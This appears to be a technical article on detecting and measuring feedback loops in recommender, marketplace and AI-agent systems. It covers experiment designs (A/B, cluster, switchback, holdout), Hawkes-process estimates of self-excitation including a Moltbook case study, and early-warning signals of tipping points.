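Imagine a music service with 1,000 songs. Raising one song's score by 1 raises its own next score by 0.001 and every other song's by 0.00095, perhaps because a good recommendation makes listeners a little more willing to try the others. With a standard error of 0.006, an own-song slope of 0.001 looks like zero. But if all the scores rise by 1 together, each comes back higher by

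0.001 + 999 × 0.00095 ≈ 0.95

The service as a whole has a loop gain of 0.95 and would multiply a steady push by 20.

Independent noise barely affects this loop because it cancels out across songs. If the noise on each song has a standard deviation of 0.25, its average over 1,000 songs has a standard deviation of only 0.008. The experimenter could instead move all the scores up or down together, but then each period gives one data point rather than 1,000, and anything else that moves all the scores, such as a holiday, adds natural noise. If those natural swings are as large as the experimenter's, each of the about 400 trials needed to tell a gain of 0.95 from one of 1.05 takes a full period, so an experiment with daily changes would last more than a year.

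Cross-effects can also be negative. If songs compete for a fixed amount of listening time, a song might have an own slope of 0.5 and a cross-effect of −0.0005 on each of the other 999 songs. A boosted song gains from its own success, but the others together lose almost as much, so total listening hardly changes.

The regression can also miss slow feedback, because it measures effects only one period ahead. If listeners take six months to tire of a service, a day-to-day slope will be close to zero however large the eventual effect.

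### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the loop

Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version and the other half keep the old one. The comparison is misleading if the version one person gets affects people in the other group, a problem called interference.

Suppose a writing assistant retrains on everyone's text, and a new version nudges its users towards a stock phrase. Let x be how often a person uses the phrase:

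x = u + g·m

Here u is the direct nudge (1 with the new version, 0 with the old), m is the average use across everyone, and g is the loop gain. If g is 0.9 and half of the users get the new version, m settles at 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. People with the new version then use the phrase 5.5 times and the others 4.5 times, so the measured effect is 1. When the company gives everyone the new version, use rises to 10. The measured effect would be 1 at any gain below 1, because the feedback adds the same amount to both groups and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

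Brennan, Lin and colleagues found signs of such leakage in a recommender with millions of users (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). A new version that promoted recently published content ran in 25% of countries, but data from all countries trained the same system. After the launch, engagement with recent content also rose in countries that still had the old version, if their tastes overlapped with those of countries that had the new one. Brennan and colleagues say this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous evidence.

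Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse an algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can keep recommending a mediocre item indefinitely. In an A/B test against an algorithm that sometimes tries unfamiliar items, it performs better because it can use the good items the other algorithm finds without having to try the bad ones. They suggest giving the apparent winner a growing share of the traffic. If overall performance gets worse as that share grows, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm.

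A company can stop this leakage by training each group's algorithm only on that group's data. But each algorithm then has less data to learn from, which may reduce one's performance more than the other's and bias the comparison in a new way. The company also has to train and store two models for every test. Separating the data also doesn't stop people from influencing each other directly across groups.

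### Randomising by cluster

Another option is to assign whole groups of connected people or items, such as towns, to one version or the other. The loop then operates mostly inside each group. How well this works depends on how much influence crosses the boundaries. In the writing example, let λ be the share of influence that comes from a person's own cluster, with the rest coming from the whole population. The influence of the whole population is the same for both versions and cancels, so the measured difference is

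1/(1 − g·λ)

| Share of influence inside the cluster (λ) | Measured effect if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 |

When a feedback loop is strong, even clusters that contain 80% of the influence can show only about a third of the true effect. The shortfall is smaller for weaker loops. At g = 0.5, the same clusters would show an effect of 1.67, compared with a true effect of 2.

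In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of testing a higher host fee on Airbnb. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25% of clusters, they assigned the fee listing by listing, and in the rest they gave all the listings in a cluster the same fee. The listing-by-listing test showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, but the estimated loss was almost 20% smaller under cluster randomisation.

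The bias here is in the opposite direction from the writing example. Guests put off by a listing with the higher fee may book a similar one without it, which widens the gap between the groups. This competition could happen without feedback, so a difference between the two tests shows interference but not necessarily a feedback loop.

Randomizing by cluster makes estimates less precise because people in the same cluster resemble each other and there are fewer independent assignments. A test with 50 towns has only 50, even if a million people live in them. Holtz and colleagues report a substantial loss of statistical power.

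### Switching the whole system on and off

If no boundary contains the feedback loop, the experimenter can run a switchback experiment, which switches the entire market between versions at random times. Researchers used this design in the 1930s and 1940s to test diets on dairy cows. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so effects can't spread between groups, but they do carry over from one period to the next.

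*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares two rules for assigning drivers by switching between them. The first rule always sends the nearest driver, and the second keeps drivers where future demand is likely. The first rule does unusually well just after the company switches to it, because the second has left drivers in good positions. A simple comparison therefore understates how much better the second rule is.

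Such carryover makes the error of a standard switchback shrink more slowly as the experiment runs longer. Hu and Wager show that halving the error can take eight times as many periods, rather than the four times needed without carryover. Discarding data from a burn-in period just after each switch avoids most of this slowdown if conditions are stable enough. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of switchbacks to find out how long the carryover lasts.

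Loops near the threshold are the hardest to measure. If the carryover is multiplied by the loop gain each round, Hu and Wager's rule for a test of 1,000 rounds gives a burn-in of about 5 rounds at a gain of 0.5 and 67 at 0.95. At 0.95, the test has room for only 14 blocks. At a gain of 1 or more, the carryover never fades, and their analysis excludes systems in which early effects accumulate or persist.

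Running the test for longer gives the market more time to change. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that the design needs enough time to collect data but also assumes that the market doesn't change much in that time. AI products that get a new model every few months will often violate that assumption. Users may also dislike a product that keeps changing. Holtz and colleagues think switchbacks fit Airbnb poorly because guests often browse for days or weeks before they book.

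Some recent designs switch many units on different schedules to get more information from each period. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) does this while allowing for carryover. It reports lower standard errors than comparable designs in simulations on e-commerce data, and also describes two online experiments. Most published uses still seem to be in marketplaces, advertising and recommenders. A chatbot company could randomise a memory feature by school or workplace in the same way, but it would need to know which users influence each other.

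### Holding some people out for years

Measuring a slow loop calls for a holdout group, a random set of people whom the company leaves out of a change for months or years. In Google search, for example, extra ads bring in money at once, but they lower the average quality of ads, and users gradually learn to ignore them. This is a damping loop, and a short test measures only the initial gain. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how to measure this learning. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, Google cut ads on mobile devices by 50% as a result.

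Short experiments can greatly underestimate long-term effects. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month test would have suggested. The paper's own study uses a holdout group that Facebook has kept since 2013, in which 0.5% of users see almost no ads. In 2022, users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than the holdout group, but the two groups put nearly the same value on having access to it. Tracking only time spent would therefore have led to a different conclusion than asking users what the service was worth to them.

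A holdout can capture slow effects, but it doesn't remove interference. People in a 0.5% holdout live among the other 99.5%, so the comparison misses any effect that reaches them through friends, prices or shared training data. In the writing example, a small holdout would show the same difference of 1 after ten years as after ten days. Keeping people on an old version also gets expensive, and if the change is good, they go without it for years.

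### Is it right to experiment on a harmful loop?

Adding slight noise to search rankings is hard to object to, particularly if the noise is smaller than the system's ordinary variation. Randomising credit predictions is more objectionable because, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, it would effectively randomise people's interest rates. They note that regulation is also an obstacle.

Feedback complicates the ethics of an experiment because the effects may continue after it ends. At a gain of 0.95, half of a disturbance remains after 13 or 14 rounds, and near a tipping point the system might never return to its earlier state. Consent is also difficult, because users in Facebook's ad holdout don't know which group they are in, and interference spreads effects to people outside an experiment. The designs that best measure a shared loop tend to disturb the most people, since a cluster test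 changes conditions for a whole town and a switchback changes them for a whole market.

Releasing a feature without an experiment can also harm people, because the company exposes everyone to the feedback loop at once and has no comparison group to help it notice the harm. It is usually better to randomise the remedy. A company that suspects its chatbot of reinforcing delusions shouldn't assign anyone to a more agreeable version, but it could release a less agreeable one to communities in random order and stop the experiment early if the results are clear.

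Some systems already contain randomness. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that noise added to protect privacy can serve the same purpose as noise added for an experiment. Before running an experiment, a company can also simulate feedback on its own logs, as Wager and colleagues did, to find the smallest disturbance that would reveal a loop worth worrying about.

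## What can records of past behaviour show without an experiment?

Outside researchers and regulators rarely have the control over a system that an experiment requires, but they can often get a record of who did what and when. Posts, purchases and trades nearly always come in bursts. A burst may occur because earlier events triggered later ones or because something outside triggered them all, and without an experiment only statistics can separate the two.

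### Events that trigger events

The usual tool is a self-exciting event model, or Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. It gives the rate of events at time t as

rate(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

The background rate μ covers events with outside causes. Past events occurred at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and each contributes an extra rate φ that fades over time. Suppose that a forum post at first raises the rate of further posts by half a post per hour, and that this extra rate fades exponentially with an average delay of one hour. The area under φ, called the branching ratio n, is then 0.5, so each post directly triggers half a further post on average.

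If each event, such as a post, directly triggers n others on average, and those trigger more in turn, the generations add up like the rounds of a loop under a steady push. One outside event then leads to an average of 1/(1−n) events, including itself, which is 2 if n = 0.5 and 20 if n = 0.95. All but the first are triggered, so n is also the share of events that the system generates itself, 50% and 95% in these examples. The total stays finite only if n is below 1, the same threshold as for the loop.

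Chance matters more here, though. At n = 0.95, about 39% of outside events trigger no further events, and just over half of all cascades contain one or two events. The average reaches 20 only because a few cascades are very large, so nobody can learn much about n from a handful of cascades.

Analysts usually estimate n by searching for the μ and φ that make the observed times most likely. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offer a shortcut that needs only the number of events in each of many long windows. If events are independent, the variance of these counts equals their mean. Triggering makes events clump and multiplies the variance by 1/(1−n)², so

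n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

With an average of 1,000 events a day, a variance of 1,000 implies n = 0, 4,000 implies n = 0.5, and 400,000 implies n = 0.95.

### Telling an outside shock from self-driven growth

Web searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian tsunami of December 2004 and then fell. Searches for a Harry Potter film rose before its release and declined about as gradually afterwards. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, start from this contrast and look for the same patterns in daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months.

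The model of video views is a Hawkes process in which people take a while to act on a prompt, and long delays are fairly common. The direct influence of a prompt fades as 1/t^(1+θ), where t is the time since the prompt and θ is between 0 and 1. If viewers rarely pass a video on, views after an outside shock decline at this same rate. If they pass it on so often that each view directly leads to almost one more on average (n close to 1), the later second-hand and third-hand views slow the decline. If the burst grew by word of mouth without any shock, views also climb before the peak.

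| Type of burst | Before the peak | Decline after the peak | Decline if θ = 0.4 | Views on day 10, relative to day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | sudden jump | 1/t^(1+θ) | 1/t^1.4 | 4% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | sudden jump | 1/t^(1−θ) | 1/t^0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | gradual rise | 1/t^(1−2θ) | 1/t^0.2 | 63% |

About 90% of the videos had little activity or looked random. Crane and Sornette sorted the other 500,000 or so into three groups by the share of views that fell on the peak day, and the most common exponents in the groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Sorting by peak share would probably have put the groups in this order anyway, but it wouldn't have made a single value of θ fit all three. The rises also fit, because only the videos with the slowest declines had marked growth in views before the peak.

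The decline is no use for early detection because it comes after the burst. The rise comes early enough to help, but a gradual rise can also have an outside cause. Studios advertise a film more heavily as its release approaches, which might explain the rise in Harry Potter searches without any word of mouth.

Selection is another problem. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, point out that earlier studies of book sales and YouTube views picked out blockbusters, where n is close to 1. Such studies can't show how strong feedback usually is.

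### The dispute over financial markets

Filimonov and Sornette estimated n for a whole market, using futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1998 to 2010. Each event was a change in the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. They assumed a constant background and exponential decay, and fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes, in which a constant background seemed reasonable. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until 2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading.

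They also proposed n as a warning sign. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, n rose above its 95th percentile at about 14:30 and peaked at 0.95 fifteen minutes later. When n crossed that level, trading was growing no faster than it had on 27 April, when prices fell similarly after a downgrade of Greek debt but n stayed in its normal range. This is suggestive, but 5% of readings exceed a 95th percentile by definition. With a new estimate every five minutes, an ordinary trading day would produce about four such alarms.

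Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud studied the same contracts in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013) and found n close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. They modelled the influence of each event as fading by a power law, which allows for slow, long-lasting effects, and fitted two months of data at a time.

To explain the disagreement, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets in which n was always exactly 1 and only the traders' reaction times shortened over the years. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimates of n were below 1 and rose steadily. The method uses half-hour windows, so it misses triggering that takes longer than that. As traders reacted faster, more of the triggering fell inside the window, and the estimate rose although n had not changed. Hardiman and colleagues accept that short-term feedback grew, but not that total feedback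 did.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that fitting two months at a time biases the estimate of n towards 1, because the number of price changes per day varied two- to fivefold within such a period. They joined two simulated stretches that each had a true n of 0.5 but different background rates. A 40% difference between the rates raised the estimate to 0.9, and a 60% difference raised it to 1. They also got estimates near 1 by joining stretches of independent events, for which the true n is 0.

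The variance formula shows why. Suppose that no event triggers any other, but the background rate is 900 events a day on half of all days and 1,100 on the rest. The daily counts then have a mean of 1,000 and a variance of about 11,000, and the formula gives n ≈ 0.70. With background rates of 600 and 1,400, it gives n ≈ 0.92. The true n is 0 in both cases, and all of the extra variance comes from the changing background.

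The reply found further problems:

- Power-law decay is flexible enough to treat an unusually long lull as slow triggering. Replacing 1% of the gaps between events with gaps twice as long as the longest one raised the estimate from 0.7 to 0.98. With exponential decay, the estimate hardly moved.
- Exchanges send out price changes in bundles. In a simulation with one bundle per second, treating the times as accurate to the millisecond gave independent events an n of about 0.86.
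- Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the average pattern of trading over a day. This correction still counts much of the trading after unexpected news, such as the US interest-rate decision of 18 September 2007, as self-generated.

Filimonov and Sornette concluded that their own estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 was still correct. But their method underestimates n, as they had acknowledged in 2012, because a short window leaves out earlier events that triggered some of the events inside it. When they simulated markets with a true n of 0.99 and very slow decay, exponential fits to half-hour windows also gave values that were too low. So each side's method is biased towards that side's conclusion. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud again found values close to 1 with their variance shortcut, but a shifting background inflates that estimate as well.

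More data may not settle the matter. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) proves that a finite record can't reliably separate very slow triggering from background events, because the two look nearly the same in the data. If influence fades as 1/t^1.45, the rate that Hardiman and colleagues found for longer delays, the paper's formula implies that halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much data, instead of the usual four.

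Outside finance too, a trend that the model leaves out can look like amplification. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) warns of this and notes that assuming a constant background has also led to false conclusions about earthquakes. Researchers have also fitted feedback models to chat logs of people with delusions, where a worsening illness could be mistaken for amplification.

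One remedy is to let the background rate change over time. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimates a changing background together with the triggering, and *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) adjusts for the economic cycle before it estimates n. But if the background follows total activity too closely, the model counts most of the triggering as background and n falls towards 0, as Filimonov and Sornette note. The analyst therefore has to decide how quickly outside causes can change, which can't be determined from the event times alone. For this reason, a range of n values under several plausible backgrounds is much more informative than a single value.

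### Resemblance, common causes and Granger causality

Records that identify people can show whether someone's friends acted first, but not whether those friends influenced them. People tend to befriend others who resemble them, a pattern called homophily, and similar people can act alike without influencing each other.

Suppose that half of a population likes programming, the other half doesn't, and everyone's friends are in their own half. An AI coding assistant is adopted by 80% of the people who like programming and 10% of those who don't, and friends don't influence anyone's choice. Even so, 72% of people with a friend who has adopted the assistant adopt it themselves, compared with 23% of people with a friend who hasn't. An analyst who attributed this gap to influence would wrongly infer strong amplification.

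Comparing people within each half makes the gap disappear, but only if the record contains the trait that matters. Knowing the order of events doesn't solve the problem either. If keener people adopt earlier and have keen friends, early adopters' friends will tend to adopt soon after them, even if nobody influences anyone else.

A shared outside cause can mislead in the same way. People in the same city see the same advertisement, and agents running on the same model all change when the developer updates it.

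Researchers often try to establish direction with a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether the past of one series, x, helps to predict another, y, better than the past of y does alone. The analyst fits two equations:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + error

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + error

If the second equation predicts significantly better, x "Granger-causes" y. (Real tests use more than one earlier period.) If y also Granger-causes x, the result is consistent with a feedback loop.

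The test concerns prediction, not the effect of changing x. Suppose that announcements by AI companies drive discussion on one website a day later and on another two days later, and neither site affects the other. Yesterday's activity on the first site then perfectly predicts today's activity on the second, but shutting down the first site would not affect the second. If the announcements had been recorded, including them in both equations would reveal this.

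The test can also miss real effects. If two systems respond to each other within seconds but the record holds only daily totals, the influence appears as a correlation within the same day, which the test ignores. Effective damping is especially easy to miss. Suppose moderators foresee each wave of spam and remove exactly as much as arrives. Visible spam then stays flat apart from noise, and past moderation doesn't help predict it, so the test detects no effect from moderation.

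### Do AI agents' conversations sustain themselves?

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network with an unusually rich public record. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes, but only AI agents are supposed to post, while humans watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them at regular intervals to check the site. In the first days, agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and some observers saw the beginnings of an AI society. If the agents were spurring each other on, their conversations should have grown as comments prompted more comments.

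Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, followed 223,316 comments from Moltbook's first week and found that only 9.6% received a reply, compared with about 36% in a smaller sample from Reddit. Half of the Moltbook replies came within 4.55 seconds, so a comment usually got a reply quickly or not at all. This speed comes mostly from the casual social communities, which held 85% of the comments. In technical communities, only 1.7% of comments received a reply, after a median of 104 seconds.

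Eziz also counted replies by level. Posts with at least one comment drew 5.57 direct replies on average, comments on those posts drew 0.153 each, and comments one level further down drew 0.008. With 0.153 as the branching ratio, each comment would lead to about 1.18 comments in total, including itself. Eziz considers the data compatible with a "strongly subcritical" process, meaning one with n far below 1, but treats this as a heuristic. Ranking or limits on posting could also cut conversations short.

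Two other studies also found little back-and-forth. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 93.5% of comments went unanswered in the site's first three and a half days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which covered 40 days, reports that in 85.6% of conversations no reply ever received a reply, and that 91.4% of those who posted never returned to their own threads.

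The longest record, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), contains 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 2026. The number of agents active each week rose rapidly to a peak of about 124,000, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

Another test used the shape of the discussions on Moltbook. Near n = 1, a discussion's depth and width should both grow as the square root of its size, so four times as many comments should double both. Instead, four times as many comments made a discussion an estimated 1.15 times as deep and 4.6 times as wide, because nearly all the agents were replying to the post rather than to each other. The test left out posts with 100 or more comments, where amplification would be most likely to appear. These make up only 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of all comments.

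De Marzo and colleagues also report that a ten-hour-old post attracts comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Their measure is the number of comments a post gains per half hour, divided by the number it already has. This ratio falls as 1/age even if comments arrive at a constant rate, because the total keeps growing, so it doesn't establish the tenfold drop. Interest does fade, since the measured fall was somewhat steeper than 1/age and most posts went quiet within hours.

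### Who gets the attention, and who is steering?

Attention on Moltbook is highly concentrated. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that a core of 0.9% of accounts holds a large share of the connections. The median account in their data wrote one comment, and the busiest wrote 120,969, about 8% of all comments.

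An amplifying loop could cause such concentration, since visible agents attract comments and may become more visible as a result. A script that posts around the clock could also cause it. Duplicate messages, too, have more than one possible cause. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Agents may have imitated each other, or a few people may have given many agents the same text.

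There is good evidence that people steered some of the activity on Moltbook. Security researchers at the firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify the steered accounts from their timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and human prompting should disturb that rhythm. Li measured each account's irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 54.8% scored above 1, which Li interprets as human influence, and 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests autonomy. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, with timing coordinated to within a second, wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened and their share fell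 to 0.5%.

The timing test is fairly weak evidence about any one account. Events at random times score about 1, and self-exciting events score higher, so an autonomous agent that posts in response to others could look human. A 44-hour outage in the first week could also raise an agent's score. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours would score 1.4. Li's markers of promotional and prompted content also showed no link to the timing classes. The restart provides better support for the test, because people had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

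Moltbook is also a clear example of a common outside cause. Agents fetch a checklist from the site's server, every 30 minutes by default, and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instructions with activity on the site and traced three large shifts in activity to changes in the instructions. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. About a week later, posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. In March, a redesigned checklist halved daily posts. (The 2.2 million figure may be unreliable, because Li's collection has only 447,043 comments for a fortnight that appears to include that day.) Fitting a Hawkes model with a constant background to this activity would probably give a high estimate of triggering, even though the agents were following the same new instructions.

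The records do not show self-sustaining amplification among the agents. Replies produce too few further replies, discussions of ordinary size do not deepen as they grow, and total activity fell after the launch.

The launch is harder to interpret. Holtz counted 44 posts on 28 January, about 400 on 29 January and about 7,400 on 30 January, when the site attracted wide public attention. Striking posts may have drawn press coverage that led more people to register agents, and those agents may have produced more striking posts. That loop would run partly through journalists and users, but Moltbook's comment logs record only what happened on the site.

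## Do statistical warning signs appear before a tipping point?

Estimating feedback from records requires a model of what triggers what. Some researchers work without such a model and look for critical slowing down, where a system takes longer and longer to recover from disturbances. Some systems show this pattern before a tipping point, so finding it in a record may be an early warning.

### Why recovery slows down

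Let x be the gap between some quantity, such as daily posts in a forum, and its resting level. Near that level, the simplest description is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here a is the loop gain close to the resting level, so disturbances fade if a is below 1.

As a smooth tipping point approaches, *a* rises to 1. On a graph of next round's level against this round's, the system can rest where the curve crosses the diagonal line on which the two levels are equal, and *a* is the curve's slope at that crossing. Worsening conditions shift the curve until it only touches the diagonal. The curve then has the same slope as the diagonal where they touch, so *a* is 1, and any further shift removes the resting level.

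The rise in a is what slows recovery. It also raises the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each value and the one before it, which in this model equals a. And it raises the variance. In each round the loop multiplies old deviations by a, and so their variance by a², while the noise adds its own variance s². Once the variance V has settled,

V = a²·V + s²

so V = s²/(1−a²).

| a (also the autocorrelation) | Rounds until half a disturbance has faded | Variance if s² = 1 |
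|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 25 |

The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought these signals to wide attention in the 2009 Nature article *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. The signals are attractive because they don't require a model of the particular system. But their derivation depends on assumptions, which researchers don't always state. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists four: conditions move slowly towards a point where the resting level loses stability, the noise is small and simple, the data are good and frequent enough, and conditions keep moving in the same direction.

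### How much data does a warning take?

The standard error of an estimate of autocorrelation a from n observations is roughly √((1−a²)/n). With 50 observations, that is 0.085 at a = 0.8 and 0.062 at a = 0.9. If a rises from 0.8 to 0.9 between two such windows, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.105, slightly more than the rise itself. Each window would need about 220 observations for the rise to equal two standard errors. With daily data, the two windows would take more than 14 months in total, and a would have to stay roughly constant within each.

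The variance nearly doubles, from 2.8 at a = 0.8 to 5.3 at a = 0.9, but this increase is also less than one standard error. Neighbouring values are so similar that 50 of them give an estimate of the variance only as precise as 11 independent values would at a = 0.8, or 5 at a = 0.9.

How often the system is measured also matters. If a is 0.8 from one hour to the next, only about 0.5% of a disturbance is left after a day. If the hourly a rises to 0.9, the daily autocorrelation rises from 0.005 to only 0.08. An analyst using daily data would therefore miss a large change in a system that settles within hours, as many online discussions do.

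### Tests on social systems

Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, looked for these signals in tweets about measles and its vaccine from 2011 to 2016. A measles outbreak occurred at Disneyland in California in the winter of 2014–15. In their model, social norms keep vaccination high until people see the vaccine as too risky relative to the disease, and then uptake collapses. An outbreak acts as damping because it makes the disease look more dangerous. So they expected the signals to rise before the outbreak and fall after it.

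The researchers used a classifier to sort about two million tweets from users who gave a US location, and found 883,570 pro-vaccine and 660,477 anti-vaccine tweets. They then counted tweets per day, removed the burst of tweets during the outbreak, and subtracted the long-term trend before computing the variance and autocorrelation. For pro-vaccine tweets from California, both rose in the years before the outbreak and fell afterwards, as did the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

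The other results were less consistent. For pro-vaccine tweets, variance rose in both national data sets, but autocorrelation rose in only one. For anti-vaccine tweets, autocorrelation rose in one of three data sets, and the coefficient of variation fell in all three over most of the period before the outbreak. When Pananos and colleagues counted pro-vaccine tweets by week, autocorrelation stayed flat or fell. Even in their model, which has a tipping point by design, only about two thirds of the simulated histories showed the expected rise and fall.

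The variance gave the most consistent signal, but it is also the easiest to explain by other causes. Random counts vary more when their average is higher, so a growing number of tweets raises the variance even after an analyst subtracts the trend. Pananos and colleagues reply that growth in Twitter's user base can't explain why the signals fell after the outbreak. That seems right, though interest in measles could also have risen and fallen, and the number of tweets with it. The bigger limitation is that vaccination recovered instead of collapsing, so the case can't show that the signals come before a tipping event. It shows at most that they respond to something.

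In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) analysed daily values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They also analysed four other US and European indices before the later crashes. For each crash, they used about four years of data ending at the index's peak and removed slow trends. The Dow's variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but its autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all.

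The formula V = s²/(1−a²) allows this combination if s² grows while a stays the same. On that reading, markets recovered from shocks as quickly as ever, but the shocks grew until they pushed prices into a crash. However, Guttal and colleagues mention another study that claims to find slowing down in housing-market data before 2008. The cause matters in practice because strengthening damping and reducing shocks require different measures. A company that can disturb its own system could tell weaker damping from larger shocks by injecting noise, since the share of a known disturbance that comes back doesn't depend on the size of the other shocks.

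Guttal and colleagues also scanned 115 years of the Dow for strong rises in variability and found sixteen. Nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms. Every major crash had a warning, but the lead times ranged from about three months to five years. If only alarms within a year of the crisis count, seven of the sixteen were right. Volatility, which traders compute from daily returns, didn't rise consistently before some of the same crashes, so the choice of measure mattered too.

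Direct tests on AI-mediated systems seem to be rare. The closest is a simulation in *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 agents running on GPT-4o choose each day which of three factories to work in, share information, and give or steal resources. Agents that run out of resources die. The researchers instructed varying shares of the agents to hold or lack certain values. The average surviving population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, and there was a similar effect when about three quarters emphasised power.

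These look like tipping points, and Zhang and colleagues estimate how far communities are from one. But they tried only five shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), which is too few to tell a jump from a steep slope. They also kept the mix of values fixed during each run, so no community drifted towards a threshold while being monitored. To test warning signals properly, researchers would need to change the mix slowly and raise any alarms before anyone knew the outcome.

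### Newer detectors

Analysts usually compute a signal over a moving window and summarise its trend with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Masuda (2026) points out in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* that nobody knows how large τ must be to indicate an approaching tipping point. Noise that gets stronger can push τ close to 1 even when no tipping point is near.

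Masuda's alternative uses the shape of the rise in variance. For the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, the variance is proportional to 1/√d, where d is how far the changing condition still is from the tipping point. Halving d raises the variance by 41%, whether d falls from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1, so the curve steepens as the tipping point gets closer. The method fits both this kind of curve and a straight line to the variances measured so far, and raises an alarm once the curve has fitted much better three times in a row. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two resting levels, it raised the alarm before the tipping point every time. It was less good at locating the tipping point, and the estimates made at the earliest alarms placed it much too close.

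This method is a clear improvement on τ, but it needs a lot of data. Masuda's simulations use 100 readings to calculate each variance and start testing after eight variances. With one reading a day, the first test would come after 800 days, and the longest series would take almost 14 years. Someone also has to know which condition is changing and measure it. Shocks that grow at an accelerating rate would presumably also trigger a warning, because the method uses only the variance.

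Machine-learned detectors are designed to extract more information from short records. Typically, researchers simulate many systems, some of which tip, and train a classifier to recognise those that are about to. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) applies a technique in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Machine-learned detectors can find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, but they depend on real systems resembling the simulated ones, which is hard to check for a society full of AI agents. Masuda notes that the accuracy of most methods for predicting where a tipping point lies, including the machine-learned ones, remains unclear when there is little data.

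Another way around the shortage is to measure many accounts once instead of following one account for years. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the spread across accounts is the sum of lasting differences between accounts and random fluctuations around their usual levels. The fluctuations grow near a tipping point, which should widen the spread, and only they can grow without limit. A lasting difference, such as popular accounts getting more replies than obscure ones, may shrink even as the network nears collapse if the links between accounts weaken.

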